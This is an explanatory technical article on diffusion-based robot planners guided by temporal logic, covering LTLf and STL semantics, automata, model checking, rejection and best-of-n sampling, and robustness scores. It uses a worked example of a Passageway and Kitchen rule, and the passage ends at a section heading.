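# Formal logic as a verifier inside diffusion samplers for robot planning

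## Diffusion planners, temporal logic and model checking

Logic-guided diffusion planning methods in robotics combine a diffusion model that generates whole trajectories with a program that checks them against a rule in formal logic. A diffusion model turns random noise into a sample through many small learned denoising steps, a technique best known from image generators. In a robot planner, the sample is a sequence of states, usually with the actions that lead from one to the next. A controller then executes this plan.

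A diffusion planner learns from recorded trajectories to produce similar ones, but this training does not make its plans obey rules that a user adds later. In *LTLDoG*, Feng, Luan and colleagues (2024) give the example "avoid the kitchen until you are clean". This rule constrains the order of events, while earlier work on safe diffusion, they note, dealt mainly with static constraints such as obstacles. They add a temporal logic checker to the sampling process and describe the result as the first method to combine symbolic model checking, a much older technique, with diffusion models.

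For example, suppose a robot moves on a flat floor where Passageway is a disc of radius 0.5 centred at (2,0) and Kitchen is a disc of radius 1 centred at (4,0). The rule is "not Passageway until Kitchen". Plan A goes straight through (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (3,0) and (4,0), and violates the rule at its third point. Plan B goes around Passageway, through (0,0), (1,1), (2,1), (3,1) and (4,0), and satisfies the rule.

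### How a diffusion planner generates a trajectory

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, the best-known planner of this kind. The older approach was to learn a model of how the world responds to actions and then give that model to a trajectory optimizer. A strong optimizer exploits the model's errors, producing plans that look good under the model but not in the real world. To avoid this familiar problem, Diffuser drops the separate optimizer and learns a distribution over whole trajectories, so planning is almost the same as sampling from it.

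Diffuser represents a plan as an array with one column per timestep:

$$\tau = \begin{bmatrix} s_0 & s_1 & \dots & s_T \\ a_0 & a_1 & \dots & a_T \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ the action at planning step $t$. A second index, $i$, counts denoising steps. At each denoising step, the sampler holds the whole plan from start to finish, with more or less noise. Diffuser generates all timesteps together because, when a plan has to end at a given goal, the next state depends on the future as well as the past.

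Training starts from a clean trajectory $\tau^0$ in the data and adds Gaussian noise. With small positive noise scales $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_N$, with $\alpha_i = 1-\beta_i$ and with $\bar\alpha_i = \alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_i$, the noisy trajectory at level $i$ is

$$\tau^i = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,\tau^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, I).$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_i$ falls from close to 1 at small $i$, where the trajectory is nearly intact, to close to 0 at level $N$, where it is almost pure noise.

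To run this process backwards, the sampler needs the score, $\nabla_{\tau^i}\log p_i(\tau^i)$. The score is the direction in which a noisy trajectory becomes more probable. Nobody can compute it directly, since $p_i$ involves the unknown distribution of the data. But once the clean trajectory is known, the corresponding gradient is simple:

$$\nabla_{\tau^i}\log p(\tau^i\mid\tau^0) = -\frac{\tau^i-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,\tau^0}{1-\bar\alpha_i} = -\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}}.$$

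Feng and colleagues train a neural network $s_\theta(\tau^i,i)$ to predict this quantity by minimizing the squared error, averaged over trajectories, noise and levels. Janner and colleagues train theirs to predict $\epsilon$ instead. The two targets differ only by a factor that depends on $i$, so rescaling the output of a network trained on one gives a prediction of the other.

Generation begins with an array of pure noise, $\tau^N \sim \mathcal N(0,I)$. Each denoising step then draws the next, cleaner array from a Gaussian:

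$$\tau^{i-1} \sim \mathcal N\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_i}}\Big(\tau^i + (1-\alpha_i)\,s_\theta(\tau^i,i)\Big),\; (1-\alpha_i)I\right).$$

After $N$ such steps a plan comes out.

A logical checker has a difficulty with this process, because a half-noisy array isn't a path that anyone could sensibly check. Tweedie's formula supplies something better. Averaging the simple gradient above over all the clean trajectories that could have produced $\tau^i$ gives the true score. Solving for the average clean trajectory yields

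$$\hat\tau^0 = \mathbb E[\tau^0\mid\tau^i] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}}\Big(\tau^i + (1-\bar\alpha_i)\,\nabla_{\tau^i}\log p_i(\tau^i)\Big).$$

In practice $s_\theta$ takes the place of the score. So at every level, for the price of one network evaluation that the sampler has to make anyway, there is an estimate of where the plan is heading. The mean of the denoising step is in fact a weighted sum of the current array and this estimate:

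$$\frac{\sqrt{\alpha_i}\,(1-\bar\alpha_{i-1})}{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\tau^i + \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{i-1}}\,(1-\alpha_i)}{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\hat\tau^0.$$

The estimate is an average, so it can violate a rule that every plan in the average satisfies. Suppose the training data held only plan B and its mirror image, which passes below Passageway through (1,−1), (2,−1) and (3,−1), in equal numbers. Both satisfy the rule, but their average is plan A, which violates it. The noise determines how close the estimate is to either plan. If $S$ is the sum of the three middle $y$-coordinates in the noisy array, the exact estimate of each of them is $\tanh\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,S/(1-\bar\alpha_i)\big)$. With $S=1$ and $\bar\alpha_i = 0.01$, this is about 0.10, so the estimated third point is (2, 0.10), well inside Passageway. With the same $S$ and $\bar\alpha_i = 0.81$, it is almost exactly 1, and the estimate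 is plan B. Checking the estimate early in sampling can therefore give the wrong verdict for every plan the model would go on to produce.

Diffuser offers some control over its plans. Janner and colleagues sample from a reweighted distribution, proportional to $p_\theta(\tau)\,h(\tau)$, where $h$ encodes a reward, goal or constraint. To fix the start and goal, they use inpainting, a technique from image generation. After each denoising step they overwrite the first and last states with the required values, and the network fills in the rest consistently. This works because the required states are known and belong at known steps of the plan. A requirement like "not Passageway until Kitchen" doesn't fix the state at any particular step, because the robot may reach Kitchen at any step, and which steps must avoid Passageway depends on when it does.

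Training only on trajectories that obey the rule would not be enough either. Each layer of Diffuser's network combines only neighbouring timesteps, so a single denoising step enforces local consistency, and coherence over the whole plan emerges from many denoising steps. One benefit is that the model can stitch together familiar segments in a new order. For example, after training only on straight paths, Diffuser produced V-shaped ones. But a trip that starts in Kitchen and returns through Passageway also obeys the rule, and the model would learn the crossing from such trips. It could then place that crossing before the first visit to Kitchen, which would break the rule.

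### A language for rules about order

The logic that fills this gap comes from the study of computer programs. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) considered programs such as operating systems, which are not supposed to halt and so must be judged by their behavior over time rather than by a final output. He used two operators, F ("it will be that") and G ("henceforth always"), and concentrated on two kinds of property: invariance, where something holds at every moment, and eventuality, where one situation always leads to another. He meant the framework to be general, and listed "Robot driving programs" among the systems it covers, provided that they evolve in discrete steps. He also noted useful properties of other kinds, such as the requirement that an operating system not serve a later request for a resource before an earlier one. The rule about Passageway and Kitchen has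 the same form, and the operator "until" expresses it directly.

The original semantics assumed executions that go on forever. A plan stops. The version of the logic for finite sequences is LTLf, linear temporal logic over finite sequences, and De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, gave it a careful treatment in 2013. An LTLf formula has the following syntax, where $p$ is a basic statement such as "in Kitchen":

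$$\varphi ::= p \;\mid\; \neg\varphi \;\mid\; \varphi\wedge\psi \;\mid\; \bigcirc\varphi \;\mid\; \varphi\;\mathsf U\;\psi$$

Formulas take their truth values from a finite sequence $\sigma_0,\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_T$, in which $\sigma_t$ is the set of basic statements true at step $t$:

- $p$ holds at $t$ if $p$ belongs to $\sigma_t$.
- $\neg\varphi$ holds at $t$ if $\varphi$ does not, and $\varphi\wedge\psi$ holds if both parts do.
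- $\bigcirc\varphi$ ("next") holds at $t$ if $t<T$ and $\varphi$ holds at $t+1$.
- $\varphi\;\mathsf U\;\psi$ ("until") holds at $t$ if $\psi$ holds at some step $j$ with $t\le j\le T$, and $\varphi$ holds at every step from $t$ up to but excluding $j$.

A sequence satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. "Eventually $\varphi$" abbreviates $\mathsf{true}\;\mathsf U\;\varphi$, and "always $\varphi$" means that $\neg\varphi$ never happens. (Anyone who looks up the definition in De Giacomo and Vardi should follow the formal clause for "until", since the informal gloss just before it swaps the two formulas.)

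The running rule, $\neg\mathit{Passageway}\;\mathsf U\;\mathit{Kitchen}$, has two consequences that are easy to miss in its English version. First, the robot must reach Kitchen before the plan ends. A plan that never leaves (0,0) violates the formula even though it never enters Passageway, and plan B violates it if its last point is removed. A user who wants only the prohibition needs the weaker formula "always not Passageway, or not Passageway until Kitchen". Second, the rule stops applying after the first visit to Kitchen, so the robot may then use Passageway freely.

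Finite sequences also change the meaning of some standard formulas. Over infinite time, "always eventually $\varphi$" requires $\varphi$ to hold infinitely often, which suits a robot on patrol. Over a finite plan, both this formula and "eventually always $\varphi$" mean only that $\varphi$ holds at the last step. A patrol rule written for infinite-time logic would therefore only require the robot to finish in the right place.

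### From positions to labels

A formula speaks of Kitchen, while a plan contains coordinates. The labelling function connects them: it assigns to each state, or each state and action, the set of basic statements true there. For a disc $p$ with centre $c_p$ and radius $r_p$, Feng and colleagues compute

$$\ell(p,t) = r_p - \lVert s_t - c_p\rVert$$

and count the robot as inside when the value is positive. At (2,0) the value for Passageway is 0.5, so plan A is inside. At (2,1) it is −0.5, so plan B is outside. The point (3,0) lies exactly on the edge of Kitchen and its value is 0, so plan A has not yet arrived there. It arrives at (4,0), where the value is 1.

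Every verdict about a plan depends on these choices. If the real passageway is wider than the disc, or the map puts the kitchen in the wrong place, some labels will be false, and the verdict may be wrong even if the logic is applied correctly.

Signal temporal logic, STL, builds the numbers into the language itself. Its basic statements are inequalities on a real-valued signal $x$, and its temporal operators carry time bounds:

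$$\varphi ::= f(x)>0 \;\mid\; \neg\varphi \;\mid\; \varphi\wedge\psi \;\mid\; \varphi\;\mathsf U_{[a,b]}\;\psi$$

The bounded "until" holds at time $t$ if $\psi$ holds at some time $t'$ between $t+a$ and $t+b$, and $\varphi$ holds at every time from $t$ up to $t'$. If plan B takes one second per step, it satisfies "not Passageway until Kitchen, within 4 seconds". It fails with a limit of 3 seconds because the robot is still at (3,1), outside Kitchen, at that time. LTLf represents only the order of the steps, so it can express a deadline only by counting steps with nested "next" operators. STL can also apply to continuous time, including the motion between two waypoints, which an LTLf formula over waypoints cannot check. However, LTLf has a simple translation into the finite machines that older verification methods need. The two logics are closer in practice than their definitions suggest,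 because many planners evaluate LTLf formulas with STL's robustness, a number that measures the margin of satisfaction.

### From a formula to an automaton

An automaton is a finite machine that reads a sequence of labels one at a time and, at the end, accepts or rejects it. For every LTLf formula there is an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy the formula. To see where it comes from, unfold "until" by one step:

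$$\varphi\;\mathsf U\;\psi \;\equiv\; \psi \,\vee\, \big(\varphi\wedge\bigcirc(\varphi\;\mathsf U\;\psi)\big)$$

One set of labels determines the truth of everything in this expression except the part after "next", which the rest of the plan must still satisfy. These remaining requirements become the states of the machine. The machine for the running formula has only three states. In *waiting*, the plan must still satisfy the whole formula. If the next labels include Kitchen, the machine moves to *done*. If they include Passageway but not Kitchen, it moves to *failed*. If they include neither, it stays in *waiting*. It never leaves *done* or *failed*, and it accepts a plan only if it ends in *done*.

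| Step | Plan A | Labels | State after reading | Plan B | Labels | State after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) | none | waiting | (0,0) | none | waiting |
| 1 | (1,0) | none | waiting | (1,1) | none | waiting |
| 2 | (2,0) | Passageway | failed | (2,1) | none | waiting |
| 3 | (3,0) | none | failed | (3,1) | none | waiting |
| 4 | (4,0) | Kitchen | failed | (4,0) | Kitchen | done |

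Plan A eventually reaches Kitchen, but the automaton has already failed by then, and no later step can change that. Running an automaton along a single plan like this is called trace checking, and it takes one table lookup per step.

The automata are not always this small. De Giacomo and Vardi translate a formula into an alternating automaton, with a number of states proportional to the formula's length. Converting it to an ordinary nondeterministic automaton can make it exponentially larger, and making that one deterministic, so that each label leads to exactly one next state, can cause a further exponential increase. This rarely matters for the short rules in robot experiments, but it could matter for someone who wanted to write a whole safety manual as one formula. Some requirements can't be expressed by an LTLf formula of any length, such as that a plan have an even number of steps.

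### Checking every behaviour of a system

Model checking decides whether every behaviour of a system satisfies a formula, whereas trace checking tests one behaviour at a time. Clarke and Lerda, in *Model Checking*, trace the technique to work by Clarke and Emerson in 1981 and an independent discovery by Queille and Sifakis in 1982. One of the central ideas appears earlier in Pnueli, who showed that the problem is decidable for any system with finitely many states. His argument compares the set of sequences the system can execute with the set that satisfies the formula, and automata make it possible to compute whether the first set lies inside the second.

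The input is a transition system, which consists of a set of states $S$, a relation $R$ containing the possible moves between states, and an initial state $s_0$. For example, a robot starts at (0,0), moves one unit to the right at every step, chooses freely between $y=0$ and $y=1$ at $x=1$, $2$ and $3$, and ends at (4,0). This system has eight states and eight possible executions, including plans A and B.

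The checker takes the automaton for the negated formula, which accepts exactly the executions that violate the original formula. In the example, this is the same three-state machine with accepting and non-accepting states swapped, so it accepts in *waiting* or *failed*. The checker then forms the product, whose states are pairs such as "robot at (2,1), machine waiting". Each move in the product combines a move of the robot with the machine's response to the new labels. If the search reaches a pair in which the execution is over and the machine accepts, the path to that pair is a counterexample. If it exhausts the product without finding one, every execution satisfies the original formula.

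In the example, the search can reach eleven pairs. One of them is "robot at (4,0), machine failed", which plan A and three other paths reach. One of those paths, (0,0), (1,1), (2,0), (3,1), (4,0), resembles plan B but enters Passageway halfway. Blocking the point (2,0) leaves seven robot states and four executions. The only remaining pair at (4,0) is then "done", so the checker has proved the rule for all four executions without listing them one by one. Checking plan B alone could not have proved the rule for all four.

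Model checking requires the transition relation $R$. A circuit's design defines this relation. A trained diffusion planner provides samples and a score, but no finite list of the plans it could produce, and those plans have continuous coordinates.

### Why "symbolic", and what state explosion is

The number of states limits the method. One robot on a floor of 100 cells has 100 possible positions. Ten such robots have $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, joint positions, which is too many for any computer to list in a table. The state space can grow exponentially with the number of components that run in parallel, which is called the state explosion problem.

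Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, showed how to avoid the table. Their checker encodes each state as a string of bits and represents a set of states by a Boolean formula that is true of exactly those strings. If one bit of a robot's state records whether $y=1$, the formula for "all states with $y=1$" tests only that bit, however many columns the floor has. The word "symbolic" refers to this representation of sets, not to symbols such as "Kitchen" in the specification, which every kind of model checking uses.

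They stored the formulas as binary decision diagrams, which Randal Bryant had developed in 1986. A decision diagram is a graph that tests the bits in a fixed order and shares any branches that lead to the same outcome. Each Boolean function has exactly one such diagram for a given order of the bits, so comparing two sets of states takes constant time, however large the sets are.

The checker needs that comparison to detect a fixed point. It starts from a small set, enlarges it repeatedly by the same operation, and stops when the set no longer changes. In the original example, with (2,0) open, the dangerous states are those from which the robot can enter Passageway before it has been to Kitchen. The computation begins with (2,0). The first enlargement adds (1,0) and (1,1), the states outside Kitchen with a move into the set, and the second adds (0,0). A third adds nothing, so the computation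 stops. Because the initial state is in the set, the rule fails for some execution. Each enlargement applies a fixed sequence of diagram operations to the whole set at once, so the number of operations can stay modest even when the number of states is enormous.

Burch and colleagues tested the method on processor pipelines with a small bank of registers. With 12 bits per register, the circuit had about $1.5\times10^{29}$ reachable states, far more than checkers that listed states explicitly could handle. For an 8-bit version whose only operation was exclusive-or, the diagram of the transition relation had 42,000 nodes, and verification took about 22 minutes on a Sun 3/60 workstation. The size of the diagram grew only linearly with the number of bits.

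That success depended on the regular structure of the circuits, in which little information passes from one bit position to the next. According to the same paper, decision diagrams are a heuristic and do not improve the worst case. A diagram can be tiny or unmanageably large depending on the order of the bits, and circuits that multiply numbers have no compact diagram under any ordering.

Later checkers often replaced decision diagrams with SAT solvers, programs that search for an assignment of true and false values that makes a propositional formula true. The standard technique is bounded model checking. It makes one copy of the state bits for each step up to a limit $k$ and joins them in a single formula:

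$$\mathit{Init}(s_0)\wedge R(s_0,s_1)\wedge\dots\wedge R(s_{k-1},s_k)\wedge \mathit{Violation}(s_0,\dots,s_k)$$

Any solution is a counterexample that an engineer can read step by step. For the robot above with $k=4$, plan A is one. If there is no solution, no execution of that length breaks the rule. For this robot, that would prove that the rule always holds, since every execution has exactly five states. A system that runs longer could still break the rule after step $k$, so a full proof needs either a bound on the length of the shortest counterexample or an argument by induction.

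## What a logical verifier can check: one plan, every plan, or the robot's motion

A diffusion planner may be called "formally verified" because of a claim about one plan, every plan the generator can output, or every motion of the robot that executes the plan. Each claim has its own quantifiers and needs its own assumptions. Below, $\tau\models\varphi$ means that the labels of the trajectory $\tau$ satisfy the formula $\varphi$.

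### Three claims and their assumptions

The plan claim concerns a single trajectory $\tau^*$ and has no quantifier over plans:

$$\tau^*\models\varphi.$$

Trace checking determines whether a single plan satisfies the formula. A checker can run an automaton along the plan, or it can work backwards from the last point, updating the truth of each part of the formula in constant time per point, as Kuhtz and Finkbeiner (2012) explain in *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic With Past and Bounds*. The check works the same way whether the plan came from a diffusion model or a person. The verdict holds only if the labelling function is right and the controller receives exactly the plan that passed, so it no longer applies if another program later smooths the corners of the path.

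The generator claim ranges over the set $\mathcal G$ of all plans that the generator can output:

$$\forall\,\tau\in\mathcal G:\quad \tau\models\varphi.$$

Taken literally, this is almost always false for a diffusion model. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so if the last denoising step adds noise like the others, every array of the right size has positive probability density, and $\mathcal G$ contains all of them, including plan A. A useful guarantee must restrict the noise to a bounded set or allow a small probability of failure, and it needs a proof about the network that covers all the remaining noise. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) pursues such a guarantee by searching the generator's latent space, the space of its random inputs, with methods for verifying probabilistic models.

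The motion claim concerns the robot. Let $\xi(\tau^*,x_0,w)$ be the motion that results when the controller executes $\tau^*$ from the starting state $x_0$ under disturbances $w$, such as wheel slip. The claim is

$$\forall\,x_0\in X_0\;\;\forall\,w\in W:\quad \xi(\tau^*,x_0,w)\models\varphi.$$

Verifying the robot's motion requires a model of the robot and its controller, and bounds on the starting states and disturbances. Suppose someone has proved that a robot executing plan B always stays within 0.4 of the straight lines between its waypoints and ends within 0.4 of (4,0). Those lines stay at least 1 from the centre of Passageway, whose radius is 0.5, and (4,0) is the centre of Kitchen, so every such motion satisfies the rule. The hard part is proving the 0.4 bound, which is a task for closed-loop verification. Maler writes in *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification* that any verification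 assumes, among other things, a very faithful model and formal requirements that really separate acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. He thinks very few systems with physical parts have both.

Proving the generator claim would not prove the motion claim, because a plan can satisfy the formula and still be bad to execute. Plan C, for example, consists of (0,0), (1,0), (3,0), (4,0) and (4,0) again. None of these points lies in Passageway, so the automaton ends in *done*. But a robot can't jump from (1,0) to (3,0), and if the controller drives it straight between them, it goes through the middle of Passageway.

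A trace checker can also check the robot's actual motion, which is called runtime verification. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) notes that this works even for a black box, since it needs only observed executions. The paper also argues that checking an unfinished run requires a third verdict, "inconclusive". For example, the verdict is inconclusive if the robot has so far entered neither Passageway nor Kitchen, because it hasn't yet obeyed or broken the rule.

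### What LTLDoG means by "symbolic model checking"

Feng and colleagues call LTLDoG "the first method that fuses symbolic model checking" with diffusion models. Model checking covers every behaviour of a system, so a reader would expect LTLDoG to establish something like the generator claim.

At each denoising step, the main variant of LTLDoG takes the estimated clean trajectory $\hat\tau^0$ and computes a score that is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it doesn't. The gradient of this score then adjusts the plan. This is trace checking rather than model checking, with smooth versions of minimum and maximum so that a gradient exists. It scores one trajectory at a time, without a transition relation or a search of the state space, so the only counterexample it could find is the trajectory it is scoring. Feng and colleagues include exact checking with finite automata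 in their derivation but set it aside because it has no gradient. Their other variant uses a neural network trained to predict the score, which is even further from model checking.

The term "model checking" is defensible here. In logic, a model of a formula is a structure that makes the formula true. As Maler explains, a sequence that satisfies a temporal formula is a model of it, so checking one trajectory is checking a model in the original sense. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner likewise define path checking as the special case of model checking in which the model is a single path. LTLDoG's formula language and semantics come from the same tradition. The word "symbolic" is harder to defend, because LTLDoG doesn't represent sets of states. In their conclusion, Feng and colleagues drop that word and write of "soft" model checking, which is fairer.

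Checking one path is also far easier than checking every run of a system. Sistla and Clarke showed in 1985 that deciding whether all runs of a finite system satisfy an LTL formula is NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, depending on the temporal operators. *The Tractability of Model-Checking for LTL* (Bauland, Mundhenk and colleagues, 2008) starts from this result. Checking one path takes polynomial time, and Kuhtz and Finkbeiner proved that parallel hardware can greatly speed it up. A sampler can therefore repeat the check at every denoising step.

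LTLDoG's gradient pushes each plan towards satisfying the formula, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee even that the plan it returns satisfies the formula.

### Draw, check and discard

The simplest design that gives a guarantee leaves the diffusion model unchanged. A program samples a plan from the model, checks it exactly, and returns it if it satisfies the formula. Otherwise, the program discards the plan and samples another.

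Let $p$ be the probability that a single draw satisfies $\varphi$, and let $E$ be any set of satisfying plans. The loop returns a plan from $E$ on draw $k$ if the first $k-1$ draws fail and the next one lands in $E$. Since the draws are independent,

$$\Pr(\text{returned plan}\in E)=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-p)^{k-1}\Pr(\tau\in E)=\frac{\Pr(\tau\in E)}{p}=\Pr(\tau\in E\mid\tau\models\varphi).$$

So accepted plans follow the generator's own distribution, conditioned on the formula. If one satisfying plan was twice as likely as another before, it still is. Feng and colleagues want LTLDoG to sample from this same distribution, and their guidance approximates it. The expected number of draws is

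$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}k\,(1-p)^{k-1}p=\frac1p.$$

If the robot with eight possible paths chooses among them uniformly, then $p=1/2$, because four of the paths enter Passageway too early. The loop needs two draws on average and returns each of the other four paths with probability 1/4. Every plan the loop returns obeys the rule, even though a model checker correctly reports that the robot can break it. The generator claim is false for the generator alone, but adding a filter makes it true without any proof about a neural network.

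The drawback is that the loop may never return a plan. If $p=0$ it runs forever, and with a limit of $n$ draws it returns no plan with probability $(1-p)^n$. As an example of a realistic $p$, Feng and colleagues report that 9.5% of the plans from Diffuser without guidance avoided three forbidden blocks in a simulated maze. At that rate the loop needs about 10.5 draws on average, and with a limit of 40 draws it returns no plan about 2% of the time.

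In the largest maze, the rate was 13.5% for randomly generated rules about order. This is an average over many formulas and starting points, so it doesn't mean that seven or eight draws are enough for a given problem. Some formulas were trivial to satisfy from where the robot started, and others may have been impossible because of the walls, so the loop could finish at once on some problems and never finish on others. In simulations of two real rooms, Diffuser's rate on temporal rules was 0.0%.

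Repeated failure doesn't show whether satisfying a formula is impossible or just rare. After a hundred straight failures, a success probability $p$ of just under 3% is still consistent with the evidence at the usual 95% level. Proving that no satisfying plan exists again requires model checking, which searches a model of the floor and the robot's possible moves.

Filtering also concentrates any errors that the checker doesn't test for. Suppose that 98% of a generator's plans go straight through Passageway like plan A, 1% go around it like plan B, and 1% jump across it like plan C. The filter removes everything like plan A, so half of the plans it returns contain an impossible jump, up from 1% before filtering. Checking the distance between consecutive points would catch these jumps, but someone has to think of adding that check.

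### Keeping the best of $n$

A common alternative is to draw $n$ plans and keep the one with the highest robustness. If each plan satisfies the formula with probability $p$, the chance that at least one does is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p=0.095$ and $n=8$, this is about 55%. *Video Replanning via Latent Embedding Refinement and Rejection-Based Sampling* (2025) uses the same expression to explain why drawing several plans helps a robot, but presents it as an intuition, not a guarantee.

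Best of $n$ always returns something, and in a fixed time. That's convenient, but when all $n$ plans violate the formula it returns the one with the least bad violation, unless the program looks at the sign of the score. The method also changes the distribution. If $F(r)$ is the probability that a draw has robustness at most $r$, and no two plans tie, the returned plan has density

$$n\,p_\theta(\tau)\,F(\rho(\tau))^{\,n-1},$$

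where $\rho(\tau)$ is the robustness of $\tau$. The last factor favours plans with wide margins, and does so more strongly as $n$ grows. Rejection, by contrast, treats a plan that clears Passageway by a centimetre the same as one that clears it by a metre. Wide margins help with the motion claim, since they leave room for tracking errors, but they can also mean longer detours and less variety.

*Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (Eappen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) combines both methods in a planner for teams of robots, where each robot can have its own STL formula. In each round, the planner draws eight candidate plans for the team and keeps the one with the highest exact robustness. Within that team plan, it fixes each robot's plan whose robustness exceeds a small positive threshold, and in later rounds it redraws only the other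 robots' plans.

This shortcut matters a great deal for large teams. If each of 32 robots had an independent 80% chance of a satisfying plan, a single draw would give every robot one with probability $0.8^{32}$, less than one in a thousand. Redrawing only the failed plans would take about three rounds on average. The shortcut works only when the team's formula is a conjunction of the robots' individual formulas. When a task requires several robots together, Eappen and colleagues have to test the team's plan as a whole.

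Their planner stops after at most 40 resamples and returns the best plan it has found, even if that plan violates the formula. They state that acceptance certifies satisfaction "at the plan level only", and their simulations support this. With 32 cars, at least 84% of runs satisfied the formulas without a collision. Collisions caused most of the failures, and very few came from plans that violated their formulas. The measured safety rate fell from 95% with 32 cars to 42% with 128.

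### Why put the checker inside the sampler

The main reason is that every rejected plan wastes a complete sampling run, which takes 256 denoising steps in the planner of Eappen and colleagues, and does nothing to improve the next draw. Long formulas make this much worse. If a rule has five independent requirements and each holds in 30% of plans, the probability that a plan meets all five is $p=0.3^5$, or about 0.0024. The loop would need about 410 draws on average, or roughly 105,000 denoising steps.

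Guidance uses the score during sampling to raise $p$. In the simulated rooms where none of plain Diffuser's plans satisfied the temporal rules, well over half of LTLDoG's did. If a guided draw takes $c$ times as much compute as a plain one and succeeds with probability $p_g$, guidance followed by filtering uses less compute whenever $p_g/p>c$.

But the accepted plans now follow the guided sampler's distribution, conditioned on the formula, which may differ a lot from the original distribution. A strong push towards a high score can produce plans, such as plan C, that the unguided model would hardly ever draw. A version of this problem led Janner and colleagues to drop the separate optimizer.

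### An exact check at the end

Any guided sampler can end with an exact trace check that passes on only the plans that satisfy the formula, however the sampler produced them. A misleading estimate early in sampling, or a softened score with the wrong sign, then leads to extra draws but can't let a violating plan through. The check takes little compute compared with even one sampling run, but LTLDoG's published algorithm doesn't include it. Eappen and colleagues use a differentiable approximation of robustness for guidance and the exact value for acceptance. This is the right way to use the two, but their fallback at the limit gives up the guarantee.

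The program therefore needs a better rule for what to do when every draw fails. It could use an older plan that has already passed, provided the robot is still where that plan begins. It could also keep the robot still, which would satisfy "always not Passageway" but violate "not Passageway until Kitchen" if the robot is outside Kitchen.

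## Turning a true-or-false verdict into a score with a gradient

An automaton can reject plan A, but a sampler can't use that verdict to work out how to repair the plan. Suppose the third point of plan A moves straight up, from (2,0) to (2,y). The automaton ends in *failed* for 0 ≤ y < 0.5 and in *done* for y ≥ 0.5. Raising the point to y = 0.4 brings the plan much closer to obeying the rule but doesn't change the verdict. As a function of the plan's coordinates, the verdict is constant almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero there. At the edge of the disc, the verdict jumps and has no gradient. Robustness replaces the verdict with a number that changes as the plan gets closer to obeying the rule.

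### Robustness, operator by operator

The definition starts from the signed distance $\ell(p,t)$, which is positive when the robot is inside region $p$ at step $t$. It then turns "and" into a minimum, "or" into a maximum and "not" into a change of sign. For a plan with steps $0,\dots,T$:

- $\rho_t(p)=\ell(p,t)$
- $\rho_t(\neg\varphi)=-\rho_t(\varphi)$
- $\rho_t(\varphi\wedge\psi)=\min\{\rho_t(\varphi),\rho_t(\psi)\}$, and $\rho_t(\varphi\vee\psi)$ is the corresponding maximum
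- $\rho_t(\bigcirc\varphi)=\rho_{t+1}(\varphi)$, or $-\infty$ at the last step
- $\rho_t(\text{always }\varphi)=\min_{j\ge t}\rho_j(\varphi)$ and $\rho_t(\text{eventually }\varphi)=\max_{j\ge t}\rho_j(\varphi)$
- $\rho_t(\varphi\;\mathsf U\;\psi)=\max_{j\ge t}\,\min\big\{\rho_j(\psi),\;\min_{t\le i<j}\rho_i(\varphi)\big\}$

In the rule for "until", each step $j$ is a possible witness, meaning the moment when $\psi$ comes true. The inner minimum scores a witness as the lower of two values, $\psi$ at step $j$ and the lowest value of $\varphi$ before it. The outer maximum takes the best of these scores. *STL-SVPIO* (Zheng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same definition for STL, except that it puts time bounds on the witnesses and also requires $\varphi$ at the witness itself. This last requirement makes no difference here because Passageway and Kitchen don't overlap.

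For the rule "not Passageway until Kitchen", plans A and B have these values:

| Step | A: not Passageway | A: Kitchen | A: witness score | B: not Passageway | B: Kitchen | B: witness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | −3 | −3 | 1.5 | −3 | −3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −2 | −2 | 0.91 | −2.16 | −2.16 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | −1.24 | −1.24 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.91 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

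The best witness score is −0.5 for plan A and +0.5 for plan B. These scores are in units of distance on the floor. Moving a waypoint changes each of its label values by at most the distance moved, and taking minima and maxima never makes a change larger. So plan B still obeys the rule if every waypoint shifts by less than 0.5, and repairing plan A requires moving at least one waypoint by 0.5 or more.

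A plan with positive robustness satisfies the formula, and a plan with negative robustness violates it. This is the soundness theorem, and its proof is an induction on the structure of the formula. A basic statement is true exactly when its label value is positive. A minimum is positive exactly when all its arguments are, which matches "and" and "always". A maximum is positive exactly when at least one argument is, which matches "or" and "eventually". For "until", a positive value means that $\psi$ is positive at some step $j$ and $\varphi$ is positive at every earlier step, which is the LTLf definition. Negation swaps the two halves of the theorem, except at zero. At (3,0), on the edge of Kitchen, "Kitchen" and "not Kitchen" both have robustness 0, so the theorem doesn't determine whether a plan that scores exactly 0 satisfies the formula.

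Since the score depends only on the waypoints, plan C, which jumps across Passageway, gets +0.5, the same as plan B.

An experiment with LTLDoG suggests that the size of the score is useful as well as its sign. Feng and colleagues compared the score-predicting network that guides LTLDoG's second variant with one trained only on true-or-false labels. The network trained on true-or-false labels still has a gradient, because a network's output varies smoothly whatever labels it was trained on. In the smallest maze, on the training formulas, 31.1% of plans satisfied their formula without guidance, compared with 41.1% when guided by the network trained on true-or-false labels and 56.3% when guided by the one trained on real-valued labels.

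### What softening the minimum and maximum costs

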